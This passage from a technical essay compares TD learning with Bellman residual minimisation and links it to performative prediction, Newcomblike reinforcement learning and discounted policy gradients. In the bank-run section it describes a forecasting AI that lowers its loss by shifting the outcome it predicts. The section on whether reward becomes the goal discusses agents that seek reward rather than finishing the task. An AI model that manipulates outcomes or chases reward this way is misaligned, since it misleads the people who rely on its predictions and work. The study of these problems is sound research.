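For a fixed θ, this is ordinary regression. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that freezing the target also stops the variance term in the squared TD error from depending on the weights being fitted.

TD(0)'s average update takes one gradient step on w before copying w into θ. An agent with a target network takes several steps before copying, and complete refitting continues until it reaches the best w.

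The next table shows complete refitting in the chain with one shared value, starting at w = 0.990, where the Bellman error is smallest. The errors are mean squared errors against the targets frozen in that round.

| Round | w at the start | Error before refitting | Error after refitting | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.00495 | 0.00297 | 0.00199 |
| 2 | 0.946 | 0.00595 | 0.00555 | 0.00040 |
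| 3 | 0.925 | 0.00706 | 0.00698 | 0.00008 |

Each refit lowers the error, but the change of targets that follows raises it by more. Over the run, the error grows towards 0.0083, its value at the fixed point, although none of the learner's steps increases its current loss.

The last column, however, shrinks. It measures how much the learner could still improve its fit to its own current targets. With linear features and squared errors, this improvement equals the squared projected Bellman error, by the Pythagorean identity from earlier sections. Settai's convergence proof for neural networks uses a similar gap, with added penalties. That gap shrinks exponentially if the pull towards the current best fit is stronger than the effect of the moving target.

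Asadi and colleagues' convergence condition has the same form. F_w is the smallest curvature of H in w, and F_θ is the largest rate at which a change in θ can shift the gradient. If F_θ < F_w, TD learning converges with a suitable step size, for any number of steps between copies. In the chain with one shared value, F_θ is 0.45 and F_w is 1, so the condition holds. With features 1 and 2 and equal weights, F_w is 2.5 and F_θ is 3γ, so the condition holds at γ = 0.8, where F_θ is 2.4, but not at γ = 0.9, where it is 2.7.

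They leave open whether the length of the average TD update falls at every step under this condition. It does with a step size of 1/M, where M is the largest curvature of H in w. One step on the current loss multiplies the length of the gradient by at most 1 − F_w/M. Moving the target then adds at most F_θ/M times the old length, so the new length is at most 1 − (F_w − F_θ)/M times the old one. In the example where the loss rose for nine sweeps, F_θ is about 0.64 and F_w is 0.5, so the guarantee doesn't apply, although TD learning still converges.

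Convergence doesn't require a loss. van der Werf, Rozada and Marques (2026), in *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping*, treat the update as a map from old weights to new ones. They require the map's sensitivity to the frozen copy to be smaller than the amount by which it contracts the working copy. For linear values and small steps, this is the same condition, F_θ < F_w. They also show that the fixed point doesn't depend on how long the learner freezes the target. With independent random samples and a slightly stricter condition, the estimates approach a region around that point, and freezing the target for longer doesn't improve the guaranteed accuracy.

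The same behaviour can therefore be described with a sequence of losses or with no loss. Each TD step improves the learner's fit to its current targets, but this doesn't imply that the learner is trying to make those targets easy to fit.

### Predictions that influence what they predict

A similar choice arises when a prediction changes the world. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the prediction. If the AI publishes a probability p, the actual probability becomes

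f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A prediction is a fixed point if f(p) = p, which happens at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Each of these predictions is accurate once the AI has published it.

Suppose the AI's loss is the squared difference between p and the outcome, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. The expected loss is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first term measures inaccuracy and the second is the variance of the outcome.

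| Prediction | Actual probability | Inaccuracy, squared | Variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.054 |

Predicting a bank run with certainty gives the lowest expected loss. The prediction is slightly inaccurate, but it makes a run very likely and so makes the outcome easier to predict. The one-sample learner in the A-split example similarly reduced the variance of its targets by allowing some Bellman error.

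Oesterheld and colleagues use two terms from earlier work by Perdomo and colleagues. A prediction is performatively optimal if it has the best expected score when we account for its influence on the outcome, and performatively stable if it has the best expected score when we hold fixed the outcome probabilities it produces. In this example, 1 is optimal, and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are stable. If the scoring rule strictly rewards honesty when predictions have no influence, the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points.

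The optimal prediction is usually not a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about a randomly chosen f, an optimal prediction strictly between the extremes is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations of 948 random problems with five outcomes, the average distance between the optimal prediction and the actual probabilities was 0.10.

In an earlier post, Treutlein and Hudson examine a learner that adjusts p to match the outcomes but, because of a stop-gradient in front of f(p), ignores the effect of p on them. For the squared loss, its average update is proportional to f(p) − p, so it can settle only at a fixed point. They prove that it converges to a fixed point from nearby starting points if the slope of f at the fixed point is below 1. In the bank example, the slope is 0.4 at the fixed point 0.1, 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9. The learner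 therefore drifts to 0.1 if it starts just below 0.6, and to 0.9 if it starts just above.

TD learning with one weight follows the same rule. In the example with features 1 and 2, one round of refitting has slope 1.2γ, which reaches 1 at γ = 5/6. The learner therefore moves toward the fixed point when the discount is below 5/6 and away from it when the discount is higher.

Treutlein and Hudson prefer stop-gradients for AI systems that only answer questions. A system trained this way reports its actual beliefs. Its starting point and training details determine which fixed point it reaches, so it doesn't select the one with the best score. Treutlein and Hudson also warn that if a developer tries many learning algorithms and keeps the one with the lowest total loss over a run, the search favours algorithms that exploit their influence on outcomes, even if each update contains a stop-gradient.

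### Moving the target without moving the world

The parallel with value learning is close. The TD fixed point is like a stable prediction because it is a best fit to targets held fixed. Residual minimisation is like choosing an optimal prediction because it also counts the effect of the weights on the targets. This comparison is inferred from the formulas, as Oesterheld and colleagues don't discuss TD learning and Asadi and colleagues don't discuss predictions that influence outcomes.

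The comparison with the bank is limited because the bank's customers respond to a prediction, while the true value of state B is 1 whatever the learner estimates. When a learner only evaluates a fixed policy, changing its weights changes the targets but not the rewards or the transitions, so residual minimisation distorts only the learner's own estimates.

The argument that fixed points are honest predictions doesn't carry over to TD learning either. If an AI's prediction of a 90% chance of a bank run is a fixed point, the chance is 90% once the prediction is made. A TD fixed point only has to agree, after projection, with targets computed from the learner's own estimates, and those estimates can all be far from the true values.

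### The agent that acts on the values

When an agent uses its value estimates to choose actions, those estimates can affect the world, so we have to distinguish the value estimator's goal from the agent's. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) shows how much these goals can differ when the environment responds to the agent's policy as well as its actions.

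Their main example is Newcomb's problem. The agent can take one closed box or take that box and a second one containing a smaller prize. A predictor who knows the agent's policy has filled the closed box only if it expects the agent to leave the second box behind. In Bell and colleagues' version, if the agent takes one box with probability p, the average rewards are

- one box: 10p
- both boxes: 5 + 10p

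For any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more. But the agent's average reward over its own choices is 5 + 5p, which is highest when it always takes one box.

A value-based learner estimates a value for each action and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. In Newcomb's problem, if it keeps exploring and its policy converges, it ends up taking both boxes and earning 5, when it could have earned 10 by taking one. Its estimation error is then zero, because under that policy taking one box is worth 0 and taking both is worth 5.

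Bell and colleagues prove in general that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it becomes greedy in the limit, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose actions are all best given that the agent follows that policy. Continued exploration matters because, without it, an agent in Newcomb's problem could keep taking one box because it never learned what taking both would earn.

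The choice between TD learning and the residual gradient makes no difference here, because the problem ends after one decision, so γ can be 0, which makes the two updates identical. The result depends instead on the agent assigning values to actions while the predictor responds to the policy. Treutlein and Hudson describe the opposite case, in which a learner estimates the average score of each possible prediction and picks the one with the highest average. Because the world responds to the prediction itself, this learner finds the performatively optimal prediction. A value learner can therefore exploit its influence on the world if it assigns values to whatever the world responds to.

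Ratifiability is a fixed-point condition, and here too learning can move away from a fixed point. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions whose only ratifiable policy picks each with equal probability. Near that policy, agents that favour actions with higher estimated value learn to choose less evenly, and their policies almost surely never converge. In experiments on many other problems, such agents converged to a ratifiable policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

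*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites these results as a reason to evaluate whole policies more directly. Evaluating them this way changes the agent's objective, which a more accurate estimator of action values wouldn't do.

### Policy updates without a loss

Nota and Thomas show that updates that adjust an agent's policy directly may also not follow the gradient of any loss. The correct gradient of the expected discounted reward multiplies the contribution of each decision by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the start. Many implementations leave this factor out. All eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library did so, and the omission was mentioned in only one of the eight corresponding papers.

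Nota and Thomas apply the symmetry test to a problem with two decisions, each with its own weight. The agent gets a reward of 1 only if it picks the first action both times. Changing the second weight affects the first weight's update γ times as much as changing the first weight affects the second's update. For γ below 1, these effects are unequal, so the update isn't the gradient of any objective.

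Where this update leads can also be bad. In another example, a single weight controls every decision and γ = 0:

- Always choosing the first action earns 1, then −2, then 100.
- Always choosing the second earns −1, then 2, then −100.

The first action gives a higher immediate reward and a higher total reward. But the update counts the rewards of the first two decisions equally, and these sum to −1 for the first action and 1 for the second. The probability of the second action therefore rises towards 1, which is the worst possible result under both of the usual objectives.

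With only one weight, the update must be the gradient of some function, and here that function is the expected sum of the first two rewards. The loss-based view therefore gives the right prediction in this case, while the objective a programmer might state would give the wrong one. But the update has this loss only because the factor happens to be missing.

*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) instead describes the update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted reward. This description works well when γ is close enough to 1 for the problem, and at γ = 1 the update equals the gradient. In the example with γ = 0, however, the update points in exactly the wrong direction. Nota and Thomas contrast this with TD learning, which isn't gradient descent either but has a useful guarantee on the accuracy of its limit, at least with linear features and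 on-policy weighting. We therefore can't judge whether a method will end somewhere sensible from its lack of a loss.

Nota and Thomas's proof covers the plain average update with exact action values. Complete algorithms add other terms and reuse data, so the result doesn't automatically apply to them. Methods that omit the factor often work well in practice, and Nota and Thomas say the reason is still an open question.

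### Does training on reward make reward the goal?

Even if its updates follow the gradient of expected reward, an agent need not care about reward. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. It argues that training doesn't produce such agents by default.

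The argument is that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, those computations are probably about rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that pressing a button produces reward, but training hasn't strengthened any tendency to act for that reason. Selecting agents for high reward doesn't show that they aim for reward either, since evolution selected animals for reproductive fitness without making fitness their aim.

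The essay acknowledges that some learning methods provably reach the policy with the highest reward, but argues that the proofs require the agent to try everything, which would be disastrous in the real world. One commenter agreed that learned policies probably aren't purely optimising anything, but doubted that they depart from reward maximisation in the ways the essay describes.

A note added to the essay limits its scope to methods that adjust a policy directly without a model of the environment, such as PPO. The essay doesn't compare Bellman residual minimisation with TD learning, so it can't show which better describes a value learner's goal. Its definition is still useful because it relies on a choice the agent could face and doesn't require us to identify a loss.

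We can test value-based agents in the same way after training has stopped, when they are no longer descending a loss or moving towards a fixed point. In the A-presplit example, if choosing C over B brings an extra reward of 0.75, an agent using TD's values still picks B, while one using the residual values switches to C and earns less.
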